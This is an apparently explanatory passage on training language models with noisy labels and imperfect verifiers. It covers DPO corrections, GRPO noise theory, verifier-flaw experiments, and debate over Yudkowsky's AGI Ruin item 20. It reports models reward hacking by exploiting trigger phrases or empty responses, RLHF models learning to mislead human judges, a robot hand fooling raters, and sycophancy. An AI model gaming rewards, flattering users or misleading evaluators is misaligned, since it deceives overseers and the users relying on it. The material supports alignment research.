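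According to the Hölder-DPO analysis, the loss multiplies a label's influence by the probability the model gives that label, raised to a power γ. This γ is a setting of the method, unrelated to Im and Li's γ. With the default γ = 2, if the model favours one response by 4 in log-odds, a label for the other keeps about 0.03% of its influence. In the dialogue experiment with 40% of the labels flipped, Hölder-DPO's win rates were 63.1% and 64.7%, about five percentage points above DPO's.

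The method also estimates the noise rate. It assumes that an ideally trained model would give flipped labels almost no probability, so they would contribute almost nothing to the fit. The share of the data that the model does not explain then estimates the noise rate, and the least probable labels are the most likely to be flipped.

This assumption is reasonable for clear pairs, but for a pair with a true gap of 0.4, even a perfect model gives the flipped label a 40% probability. The film-review experiment left out close pairs, but the estimate still depended on γ. When the true rate was 40%, the estimate was 24% with γ = 2, 41% with γ = 6 and 44% with γ = 8, so the developer would need to know the true rate to choose the right γ.

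On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, with no labels artificially flipped, the estimated share of wrong labels was about 25%. Removing the suspect pairs improved every method tested, and plain DPO trained on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO trained on the original. But when the researchers read the removed pairs, they found many harmful requests to which both responses gave information. A good assistant would have refused, so it is unclear whether either label for such a pair is correct.

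A redescending loss gives little or no weight to labels that the model considers very improbable. This works when the model has learned the right pattern from the majority of labels. If most labels for some kind of question are wrong, the model will learn the wrong answer, and the correct labels will be the ones that get little or no weight.

### Where the flip rate comes from

Natarajan et al. and Chowdhury et al. try several values of the noise rate and keep the one that works best on held-out noisy data. This is sound for uniform noise because it preserves the ranking of rules by accuracy. But when ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.1, the rule that best predicts the noisy labels clears travellers who are 50% to 67% likely to be smugglers, so tuning for noisy accuracy can undo the correction.

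A value of η that works well in training is not necessarily the true rate of wrong labels. On Anthropic's dialogue data, Chowdhury and colleagues got the best results with η = 0.1, far below the 25% that Fujisawa and colleagues estimated.

Estimating the noise rate from the noisy labels requires a further assumption. If judges choose the first of two responses 70% of the time, they may have a 70% preference for it with no flips, an 83% preference with 20% flips, or a unanimous preference with 30% flips.

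To estimate the error rates, Patrini and colleagues assume that each class has some "perfect examples", whose true label is certain. If the most blatant smugglers get a + label only 70% of the time, the other 30% must be errors, so ρ₊ is 0.3. But if only 90% of the most suspicious group are smugglers, with ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.1, then 64% of the group's labels will be + and the official will overestimate ρ₊ as 0.36. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) also gives conditions that make unknown rates identifiable.

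For preferences, the equivalent is a pair in which one response is so bad that any attentive judge would reject it. Bradley–Terry randomness almost disappears on such pairs, so the error rate on them estimates the rate of extra flips. But judges may be more careless with difficult pairs than with obvious ones, which would make the estimate too low.

### What a wrong estimate costs

Misestimating a uniform noise rate matters little if the developer only needs the right verdict on each example. As long as the assumed rate is below 1/2, the corrected loss still favours the majority label. Natarajan and colleagues deliberately used wrong rates on their six datasets and usually got nearly the same accuracy as with the right ones.

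The size of a reward gap is much more sensitive. If a share q of the labels favours one response and the developer assumes a noise rate of η′, rDPO learns the gap at which

σ(m) = (q − η′) / (1 − 2η′).

Suppose a developer checks 400 comparisons carefully to estimate a true noise rate of 20%. The estimate will usually fall between 16% and 24%:

| True gap | Learned with η′ = 0.16 | Learned with η′ = 0.20 | Learned with η′ = 0.24 |
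|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 4 | No finite limit |

With η′ = 0.24, the formula gives a probability above 1 for the larger gap, so training keeps widening it. Underestimating the noise rate corrects only part of the shrinkage, but overestimating it can make the reward grow without limit on the pairs where judges agree most. When the noise rate is uncertain, a value at the low end of the plausible range is therefore safer.

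### Flip rates that differ between pairs

A correction that assumes a uniform error rate can sometimes be used when judges' errors are not uniform. Suppose judges tend to choose whichever response they see first, so they err on 10% of pairs when the better response comes first and 30% when it comes second. If the developer shows each pair in random order, every pair has a 20% chance of a wrong label, and the uniform correction applies. Randomising the order cannot help if judges favour long responses, because a response has the same length in either position.

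Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each comparison x its own flip rate ε_x. If p is the model's probability for the labelled choice before any flip, their loss is

−ln((1 − ε_x)p + ε_x(1 − p)),

which is a forward correction. A second, much simpler model predicts ε_x from the lengths of the two responses, how probable the language model finds them, and the difference in their rewards. Training alternates between the two models after a warm-up period. *RE-PO* likewise abandons the assumption that all preference labels are equally reliable.

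With ε_x = 0.5, a label has no effect. Above 0.5, the loss reverses the label and trains the model to prefer the response the judge rejected. A developer would want this for questions that most judges get wrong, and no uniform correction can do it.

Xu and colleagues' guarantee requires an accurate estimate of the flip rates, which the labels alone cannot provide. Replacing p with 1 − p and ε_x with 1 − ε_x leaves the loss unchanged, so the data fit equally well whether the majority of judges is right or wrong. Which explanation the method selects depends on the language model's predictions after the warm-up and on the simple form of the flip model.

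## Reinforcement learning with a judge that makes mistakes

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes the examples it learns from. It answers a question several times, a judge scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so the next batch of answers comes from a different distribution. In contrast, Angluin and Laird's official had no influence over who came through customs, so the distribution D stayed the same.

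A judge's average error rate depends on the responses it judges. Suppose a judge's only mistake is to accept every wrong answer that opens with a certain phrase. If these answers make up 1% of responses at first, the judge's error rate is 1%. But each one receives a full reward, so training makes the phrase more common. Once 90% of responses are wrong answers with that opening, the error rate is 90%, although the judge has not changed. Under random classification noise, training cannot raise the error rate this way, because the chance of an error is the same whatever the model writes.

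Most controlled evidence on this problem comes from automatic verifiers. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program or another model gives each response a reward of 1 if it passes a correctness check and 0 if not. Researchers can corrupt a reliable verifier in a known way, train a model on the corrupted rewards, and use the original verifier to measure what the model learned. Trusted answers are much harder to get when the judges are human.

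A verifier can reject a correct response (a *false negative*) or accept a wrong one (a *false positive*). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule-based checker that rejects 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. In one comparison on competition mathematics, a rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model verifier had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

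### The direction of learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what fixed error rates do to training. Let a be the chance that the verifier accepts a correct response (the true-positive rate) and b the chance that it accepts a wrong one (the false-positive rate). The key quantity is the difference between them,

J = a − b.

The analysis covers *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common training method. GRPO samples a group of responses to one question. It gives each response an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

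Suppose a share p of the model's responses to a question is wrong. The verifier then accepts a share

q = a(1 − p) + bp = a − Jp,

and the standard deviation of the rewards is s = √(q(1 − q)). A correct response has an average advantage of (a − q)/s = Jp/s, and a wrong one has (b − q)/s = −J(1 − p)/s. The gap between them is J/s.

Now let z be the log-odds that a response is wrong. An average update changes z in proportion to −p(1 − p)J/s, where the factor p(1 − p) reflects the need to sample both kinds of response in order to compare them. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Therefore

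rate of change of p = −c · J · p²(1 − p)² / s,

where c depends on the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the model gives both correct and wrong responses, so the sign of J decides the direction of learning. When J is above zero, wrong responses become rarer. When J is zero, the reward carries no information about correctness, and when J is negative, training makes the model worse.

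If the verifier flips each verdict with probability η, then a = 1 − η and b = η, so

J = 1 − 2η.

This is positive exactly when η is below 1/2, which is Angluin and Laird's threshold. When the error rates are unequal, J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋, where ρ₊ is the share of correct responses that the verifier rejects and ρ₋ is the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The same factor appears in Natarajan and colleagues' corrected loss. Of the two mathematics verifiers above, the rule-based checker has a J of about 0.90 and the language model has a J of about 0.50.

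### How much noise slows training

At 25% symmetric noise, J is 0.5. When half of the model's responses are wrong, s is the same with and without noise, so training runs at half its noise-free speed. It runs at about a third of that speed when 10% are wrong, and about a ninth when 1% are wrong. Noise therefore slows training more as the model improves. Late in training, doubling the number of steps cuts the error to about a quarter with a perfect verifier, but only to about a half if the verifier has any false negatives.

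Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems with randomly flipped verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt. The results after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs, were:

| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
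| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction changes where the theory predicts. The noisy runs with positive J were still behind the clean run when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have caught up.

At J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to how fast the error falls late in training, but their formulas for that phase predict a faster fall when the verifier makes only false positives. The start of training explains the result better. For a question that the model gets right 12.8% of the time, the equation predicts that the model learns more than twice as fast with 70% false negatives as with 70% false positives. The advantage reverses once the model gets more than half of its answers right.

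Two features of training can make the damage permanent even when J is positive. First, training usually includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model, and it settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A lower J weakens the effect of the reward, so more responses remain wrong however long training continues. Second, training cannot reinforce an answer that never appears, so the theory assumes that the model answers correctly at least occasionally.

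### Correcting the reward

Cai and colleagues adapted the backward and forward corrections for fixed datasets to reinforcement learning. Their backward correction makes the average reward right, just as Natarajan and colleagues' method does for the loss. It replaces the observed reward r with

r̂ = (r − ρ₋) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

If the judge rejects 20% of correct responses and accepts 10% of wrong ones, the corrected reward is about 1.29 for an accepted response and −0.14 for a rejected one. A correct response then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 1, and a wrong one averages zero. But the method requires both error rates, and its variance grows as J, which is one minus their sum, shrinks.

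The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, ρ₊. It weights each accepted response by ρ₊ and each rejected one by −(1 − ρ₊), so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with a perfect verifier. With 20% false negatives, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. A correct response has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. With 10% false positives, a wrong response has an average weight of 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J. On average, training therefore directly lowers the probability of only the wrong responses, and the correct ones gain the probability that the wrong ones lose.

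Cai and colleagues estimated the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the rule-based checker's rejections. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised a mathematics score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the false negatives depended on the format of the answer, but gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) instead estimates both error rates from a small set of responses with known labels and applies the same two rates to the whole dataset.

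A backward correction with uniform rates subtracts one constant from every reward and divides by another, so GRPO's normalisation would cancel it and leave the advantages unchanged. Both corrections therefore have to be applied after normalisation. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) describe the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate. It can restore speed lost to random errors, but it cannot identify which accepted responses were wrong.

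### How much noise can training tolerate?

Studies disagree about how harmful verifier errors are, partly because they test different kinds of error. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped the rewards for mathematics answers. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, did the same for Python programs, usually reversing the test results for a whole group of responses at once. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, left the checker unchanged but gave it wrong reference answers. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests both false positives and false negatives in school mathematics. The researchers also varied the number of responses per question to see if more computing would compensate for the errors.

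| Study | Error in the rewards | Effect compared with clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | 40% of rewards flipped | 72% accuracy instead of 75% |
| Plesner and colleagues | Up to 20% of groups flipped | Average score within 1 point |
| Plesner and colleagues | 30% of groups flipped | About 2 points lower |
| Zhu and Kang | Every reference answer wrong | 8–10% lower accuracy |
| Zhu and Kang | Human errors in 62% of a database-query dataset | 5.7–12.1% lower accuracy |
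| *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* | Random false positives and negatives | Gap remains with many more responses per question |

Lv and colleagues' result is consistent with the theory, since J is still 0.2 when 40% of the rewards are flipped, but much of the improvement may come from bringing out abilities the model already had. When they rewarded a model just for using phrases such as "First, I need to", without checking any answers, it still reached over 70%. Their other results were less robust. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another family, collapsed in Lv and colleagues' study with only 30% of rewards flipped, although J was 0.4.

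Qwen models can improve even with rewards that carry no information. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The explanation is disputed, but the model may have already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems, while a Llama model completed 3.8%. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

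Plesner and colleagues' estimates are uncertain. At 20% noise, their 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and they do not claim a general threshold. They also found that the pattern of errors affects performance even when the error rate is the same. With 10% noise, the best score for the model Qwen3-8B was 0.891 when they flipped whole groups and 0.864 when they flipped responses individually, compared with 0.900 without noise.

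Flipping all the rewards in a group with probability η reverses the sign of every advantage, so the average update is 1 − 2η times the clean one. If all the responses in a group are correct, their rewards are still equal after the flip and the group has no effect on the update. Flipping rewards individually can make them unequal. For example, if the verifier wrongly rejects one of eight correct responses, GRPO gives that response an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38. This happens more often as the model improves, because more groups are entirely correct.

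Sampling more responses per question would reduce random variation between updates, but the average update would still be weaker by the same factor. According to the theory, a model needs more training steps to make up for the weaker updates, so the persistent gap in the computing study is not surprising. Developers therefore cannot count on extra sampling to compensate for a poor verifier.

### Wrong reference answers

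Zhu and Kang checked a dataset that earlier researchers had used as an example of completely wrong labels. The labels were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had marked wrong. Using a stronger model and manual checks, Zhu and Kang found that at least 16.4% of these answers were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form. After removing the correct answers, Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems, and it did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

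A wrong reference answer is worse than judging by coin flip, because the verifier makes the same mistake every time the question appears. It rejects every correct response, so a is zero, and accepts any response that contains the wrong reference answer. J is therefore negative for that question if the model ever gives that answer. The average J over a dataset can be positive even when J is negative for many questions, as with Angluin and Laird's two kinds of traveller.

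The model's own mistakes are especially harmful as reference answers because the model easily reproduces them. Zhu and Kang's model received 149% more reward during training with wrong reference answers than with correct ones. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* explains that a label influences this kind of training only if the current model can produce a response that matches it.

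Zhu and Kang also tested forward correction and four other methods at 50% noise. All five remained 3.1–7.3% below clean training, even though Zhu and Kang gave forward correction the true noise rates. That method assumes that errors depend only on whether a response is correct, but here they also depend on the question and the particular wrong answer.

Zhu and Kang studied the effect of human errors on a task that required models to translate questions into database queries. They checked 600 human-written reference queries and corrected 372. Models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters all did better when trained on the corrected version. People had written the reference queries and did not judge the models' responses, but their mistakes still affected the models through the reward.

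### Systematic false negatives

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. A systematic error depends on something recognisable, such as a word or a format, so a model can learn to trigger or avoid it.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums of long decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for 500 steps with new problems at each step. The verifier was perfect apart from one deliberate flaw. The table shows the percentage of answers that were really correct on 500 test problems:

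| Flaw in the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Randomly rejects 20% of correct answers | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Randomly rejects 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Randomly accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers without that marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
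| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected answers with a common formula marker, the models stopped using the marker and then improved almost as usual. Even a false-negative rate near 100% at the start did not prevent learning. In another test, the verifier rejected every response in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

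The models could work around these flaws because a verifier with only false negatives never rewards a wrong answer. A response must still be correct to earn a reward, and it must also avoid the feature that leads to rejection. This works only if the model can find an acceptable form, so if the verifier rejected every answer in a subject, the model would learn nothing about that subject. The delay can also outlast the training run, as OLMo's lower scores with 50% random false negatives and with the missing marker suggest.

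### Why false positives cause a plateau or collapse

Systematic false positives let the model earn rewards without being correct. When the verifier accepted any answer close to the right value, its false-positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every response then received the same reward, so nearly every advantage was zero and learning stalled. In terms of J, a was always 1 and b rose to almost 1, so J fell to nearly zero. The models kept the skills they had gained, because estimating the answer is compatible with doing the sum.

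The word "python" led to collapse because the models wrote Python-like code and made up its output, which was usually wrong, rather than just adding the word to a normal solution. With "Certainly", they added the word at the start and mostly continued to reason correctly, so accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing.

J alone does not predict this collapse. Suppose 5% of responses contain invented code and are all wrong, while 20% of the rest are correct. The verifier accepts every correct answer and only about 6% of the wrong ones, so J is about 0.94 and the theory predicts nearly normal learning. But the verifier accepts every response with code and only 20% of the others. Writing code is also much easier to learn than adding decimals reliably. As code becomes more common, accuracy falls towards zero, although J never becomes negative. Rad and colleagues' result doesn't apply because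 it assumes that all wrong responses are equally likely to be accepted.

To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues measure a trigger's *conditional advantage*. They calculate what advantage each response would receive from a perfect verifier, then average this over the responses that contain the trigger. A positive value means that these responses tend to be better than average. They trained OLMo separately with 51 three-word phrases as triggers, all of which appeared in 5–15% of its responses before training. Four of these runs show the pattern:

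| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

Frequent triggers with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse. When the trigger was "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of solving the problem. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage became more common along with correct reasoning and led to a plateau. A rare trigger with a negative conditional advantage, such as "let me verify", tended to disappear before the model could exploit it, and training went almost normally.

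A verifier that makes fewer errors at the start of training can still train a worse model. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepted answers near the right value and restricted it to those on one side of that value. This removed about half of the original false positives, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. The restricted verifier taught the model to overestimate or underestimate, while the original had rewarded rough accuracy.

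The trick's reliability also matters. When "python" worked only 80% of the time, learning was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the models did not exploit it. A model that can solve most problems gains little from a trick that fails half the time.

Using a perfect verifier for one step in ten largely removed the plateaus. Preventing the "python" collapse required a perfect verifier on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Because the flawed verifier accepted everything, the models in effect learned only from the steps with the perfect verifier.

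The same pattern appeared with other training algorithms, in repeated runs, and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. The pattern also depended on what the model already tended to write. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never produced the word "python" during training, so that flaw had no effect on it.

### Flaws in real verifiers

Egashira and colleagues planted flaws deliberately, but models also find accidental ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which a language-model judge tended to accept responses with a generic opening. By the end, 94% of the trained model's responses were just "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the judge accepted empty responses. When Plesner and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model to judge code, the judge's scores rose while true performance fell after an early peak of 0.704. With a 30-billion-parameter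 judge, true performance reached 0.871.

Some natural false positives are harmless because the model doesn't learn to produce them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines incomplete tests for Python programs. False positives made up 8.82% of the rewarded programs, and about half of these were genuinely wrong. They raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but Gupta and Joshi note that they did not affect accuracy on new problems or become more common over 800 steps. The bugs that the tests missed presumably had too little in common for the model to learn them. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* argues that an error can even be useful if it keeps a model from settling on mediocre outputs.

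### From verifiers to reward models and people

The formula for J applies to any judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts, including a person. If the person occasionally presses the wrong button, J falls and training slows. But if a confident tone reliably makes the person accept wrong answers, it can act as a trigger, and training can make the tone more common. The experiments above don't measure how often this happens with human judges or how quickly a model would find such a trigger.

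Reward models can turn random human errors into systematic ones. A reward model trained on few labels can, by chance, learn to overrate some kind of response. It will then overrate such responses every time, and the language model can learn to write them. New human labels on the language model's current responses can expose the error.

Errors can also grow during training when an AI judge scores open-ended answers. In a medical experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge checked responses against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the response did not meet rose from 39% to 65%. This share did not rise with a stronger judge, but evaluators working without the list still preferred the original model's responses on 78.4% of prompts. The stronger judge applied the criteria more accurately, but the criteria left out part of what made a response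 good.

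## Errors that human judges share

Voting, corrected losses and extra data help only if most labels for each kind of example are right. In item 20 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argues that human feedback does not meet this condition and that a powerful AI system trained on it would learn people's mistakes along with their wishes. Readers debated the item in the comments on Zack M. Davis's *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue between Simplicia, who is hopeful about current training methods, and Doomimir, who expects them to end in disaster.

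### The argument in five steps

Yudkowsky's item is a single dense paragraph, which breaks down into five claims:

1. Human raters make systematic errors, which are "regular, compactly describable, predictable".
2. The best prediction of what raters will say therefore includes their errors. This is a fact about the ratings, so a better learning algorithm does not help.
3. A system that learns the ratings faithfully learns an inaccurate description of what people want.
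4. A system that maximises the predicted ratings will favour outputs that raters score too highly.
5. Perfect learning followed by perfect maximisation kills the people who gave the ratings.

In the theory's terms, the noise rate η(x) is above 1/2 for some kinds of comparison. On those comparisons, the rule with the fewest expected disagreements matches the majority of judges instead of the target, as it did with Angluin and Laird's two kinds of traveller.

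Suppose judges are wrong 80% of the time on 1% of comparisons, and the copying rule differs from the target only on those comparisons. By Laird's argument about contested examples, with the roles reversed, only about 1,500 comparisons give the copying rule a 95% chance of fitting the labels better than the target does. A learner that prefers simple rules may keep the target for longer, but the copying rule's lead grows by about six labels per thousand comparisons, so enough data will overcome any fixed preference.

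Error rates below 1/2 can also distort a reward model when it weighs one quality against another. Suppose accuracy is worth 2 points of reward and a friendly tone 0.5. If judges often miss the mistake and choose the accurate answer only 60% of the time when the tone is the same, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices gives accuracy only 0.4 points. A friendly wrong answer then scores 0.1 higher than a blunt accurate one, when it should score 1.5 lower. Judges who weigh the two qualities this way would choose the wrong answer on 52.5% of such pairs, so their error rate rises from 40% when the tone is the same to above 1/2 when the wrong answer is friendlier.

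The theory of noisy labels is not enough to establish the fifth claim, which also requires that the overrated outputs include catastrophic ones, that the system can produce them, and that nobody notices in time. The first four claims are easier to test.

### Biases that many judges share

Judges often miss factual mistakes, and training can make them harder to spot. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. RLHF made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long passages and by 18.3% on programming problems. Assertive wording also distorts how many factual errors annotators report. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization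 under Weak Supervision*, mention that researchers found flaws in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless.

People also like answers that agree with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering answers made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel, yet participants rated those answers higher in quality. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. The company concluded that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped weaken the signal that kept flattery in check.

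A reward model can evidently turn a slight tendency in its training labels into a strong one, so some of its bias does not come from the judges. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon, vagueness or flattery. Reward models preferred the answer with more of the feature in over 60% of cases and departed from human preferences in about 40%.

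Most of these studies show that judges lean toward an error, not that most of their labels are wrong. As in Xing's model, a mild preference for long answers leads most judges to choose the worse answer only when the difference in quality is small or hard to see.

### Deep networks and massive label noise

Simplicia objects to the second step, asking why biased ratings should cause more than a small loss of performance if neural networks can learn well from extremely noisy labels. The evidence for such learning comes from Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images, added many randomly labelled ones, and tested the trained networks on correct labels.

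| Images | Random labels per correct label | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | 10 | Over 85% |
| ImageNet (photographs in many classes) | 5 | Over 70%, counting any of the top five guesses |

The first result is surprising because about 89% of the labels are wrong. A random label is still right one time in ten, so out of every 101 labels for images of a given digit, about 11 are correct and 10 go to each of the nine other digits. With ten classes, a learner only needs the right label to be more common than any single wrong one.

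The amount of data needed grows at close to the rate the theory predicts. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues needed 2,000 correct labels when they added ten random labels for each, and 10,000 when they added fifty. Including the random labels, the total rises from 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of about 23. With α random labels for each correct one, only a fraction 1/(1 + α) of the labels carries information, and this fraction corresponds to 1 − 2η in the theory. The theory predicts that the total grows with the inverse square of this fraction, which rises by a factor of 21.5 as the fraction falls from 1/11 to 1/51.

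They also tried biased noise on MNIST, with twenty noisy labels for each correct one. Some wrong digits now appeared more often than others, such as those a network easily confuses with the true one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the right one.

### Does the experiment answer the argument?

One commenter under *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* objected that no wrong label was ever more common than the correct one. In the most extreme case, the two were equally common, and accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%. The commenter argued that if a wrong label became the most common, the network would learn it, as item 20 predicts.

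Another commenter replied that frequently giving a wrong label, even if not most of the time, is also a regular and easily described error. This commenter argued that, according to item 20, such errors should do more harm as they become more frequent, but in the experiment they did very little until the end. The first commenter answered that the test counts only the network's top choice. If 20% of the 1s are labeled 7, the network will give 7 a probability of about 20% when shown a 1, but its answer will still be 1. The second commenter pointed to a graph in which accuracy fell well before any wrong label became as common as the right one.

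A shortage of data could explain that early fall, since Rolnick and colleagues found that networks reach similar accuracy at different noise levels once they have enough examples. The point about top choices seems arithmetically right to me, and it limits how far the experiment applies to RLHF. A 20% minority of wrong labels need not change a classifier's top choice, but a reward model turns the whole probability into a score, so the minority changes the reward.

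Rolnick and colleagues also let the errors depend on an image's class, but never on the image itself, whereas human errors do depend on content. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) tested the effect of this difference in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, using 1,827 tweets in which experts, and later crowd workers, had marked each word's part of speech. Chong and colleagues replaced up to 20% of the expert labels with wrong ones and trained a language model on the altered data.

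When the wrong labels were random, or depended only on the true class, the model's accuracy on the expert labels stayed high. When the wrong labels were real human mistakes, that accuracy fell steadily as their share grew, while accuracy on a test set with the same kind of mistakes appeared to rise. A developer who tested the model on labels from the same annotators would have seen an improvement.

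Voting did not remove these mistakes. The crowd's majority label differed from the experts' label on about 20% of the words. If the experts were right, most of the votes on many of those words were wrong, as in the situation described in item 20.

### Testing against something better than the labels

A well-known early example of the fourth step, that systems exploit raters' mistakes, is a simulated robot hand that researchers trained with human ratings to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. The commenter johnswentworth, continuing Doomimir's side of the dialogue, cited this as evidence. Simplicia replied that the robot had learned from scratch, whereas a language model starts out trained on human text and a penalty keeps it close to that starting point. In a 2020 summarization experiment by Stiennon and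 colleagues, human approval first rose and then fell as the penalty became weaker, while the reward model's score kept rising.

Doomimir answered that Stiennon and colleagues still used human ratings to measure success. Such a test can show where a reward model differs from its raters, but not where the raters are wrong, for instance about a widely believed falsehood or a citation that nobody checks. Detecting those errors requires answers more reliable than the training labels.

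Burns and colleagues at OpenAI ran one in 2023. They let a weak language model play the part of the human judges, trained a stronger model on its labels, and checked the stronger model against the correct answers. They called the hoped-for result *weak-to-strong generalization*. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that later studied the same problem, gives their measure of success as

(student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor),

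where each term is a model's performance and the ceiling is the strong model trained on correct labels. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, scores 0, and one that does as well as if every label had been right scores 1.

The students usually did better than their supervisors. With a loss that reinforced the student's own confident answers, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. But students recovered only about a tenth of the gap when predicting human preferences between chatbot answers, which is the task closest to RLHF.

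The commenter who had criticised the image experiment roughly estimated from the published graphs how much of the student's remaining error was copied from the supervisor. The supervisor answered about 60% of the questions correctly. The student agreed with the supervisor on about 90% of the questions the supervisor got right and 70% of those it got wrong. The student therefore made its own mistakes on 6% of all questions and shared the supervisor's mistakes on 28%.

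The 28% is an upper limit on copying, because two models can fail on the same difficult questions even if both learn from correct labels. Another reply noted that larger students agreed less often with the supervisor's mistakes, the opposite of what one would expect if stronger models were better at copying them.

The result depends on how hard the mistakes are to imitate. In one test, Burns and colleagues added the weak model's guess to the text of each question. The student could then predict the labels by repeating the guess, and its accuracy ended up close to the weak model's. Human biases such as a preference for longer responses may be nearly as easy to imitate, since length is easy to detect.

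Later work has tried to explain when students avoid learning their teachers' errors. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove that a strong student can succeed despite imperfect labels in a simplified classification problem with more parameters than training examples. The essay *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* cites a theoretical analysis in which the method works when the student cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors, but concludes that a strong enough student should eventually learn the mistakes of a weak enough teacher.

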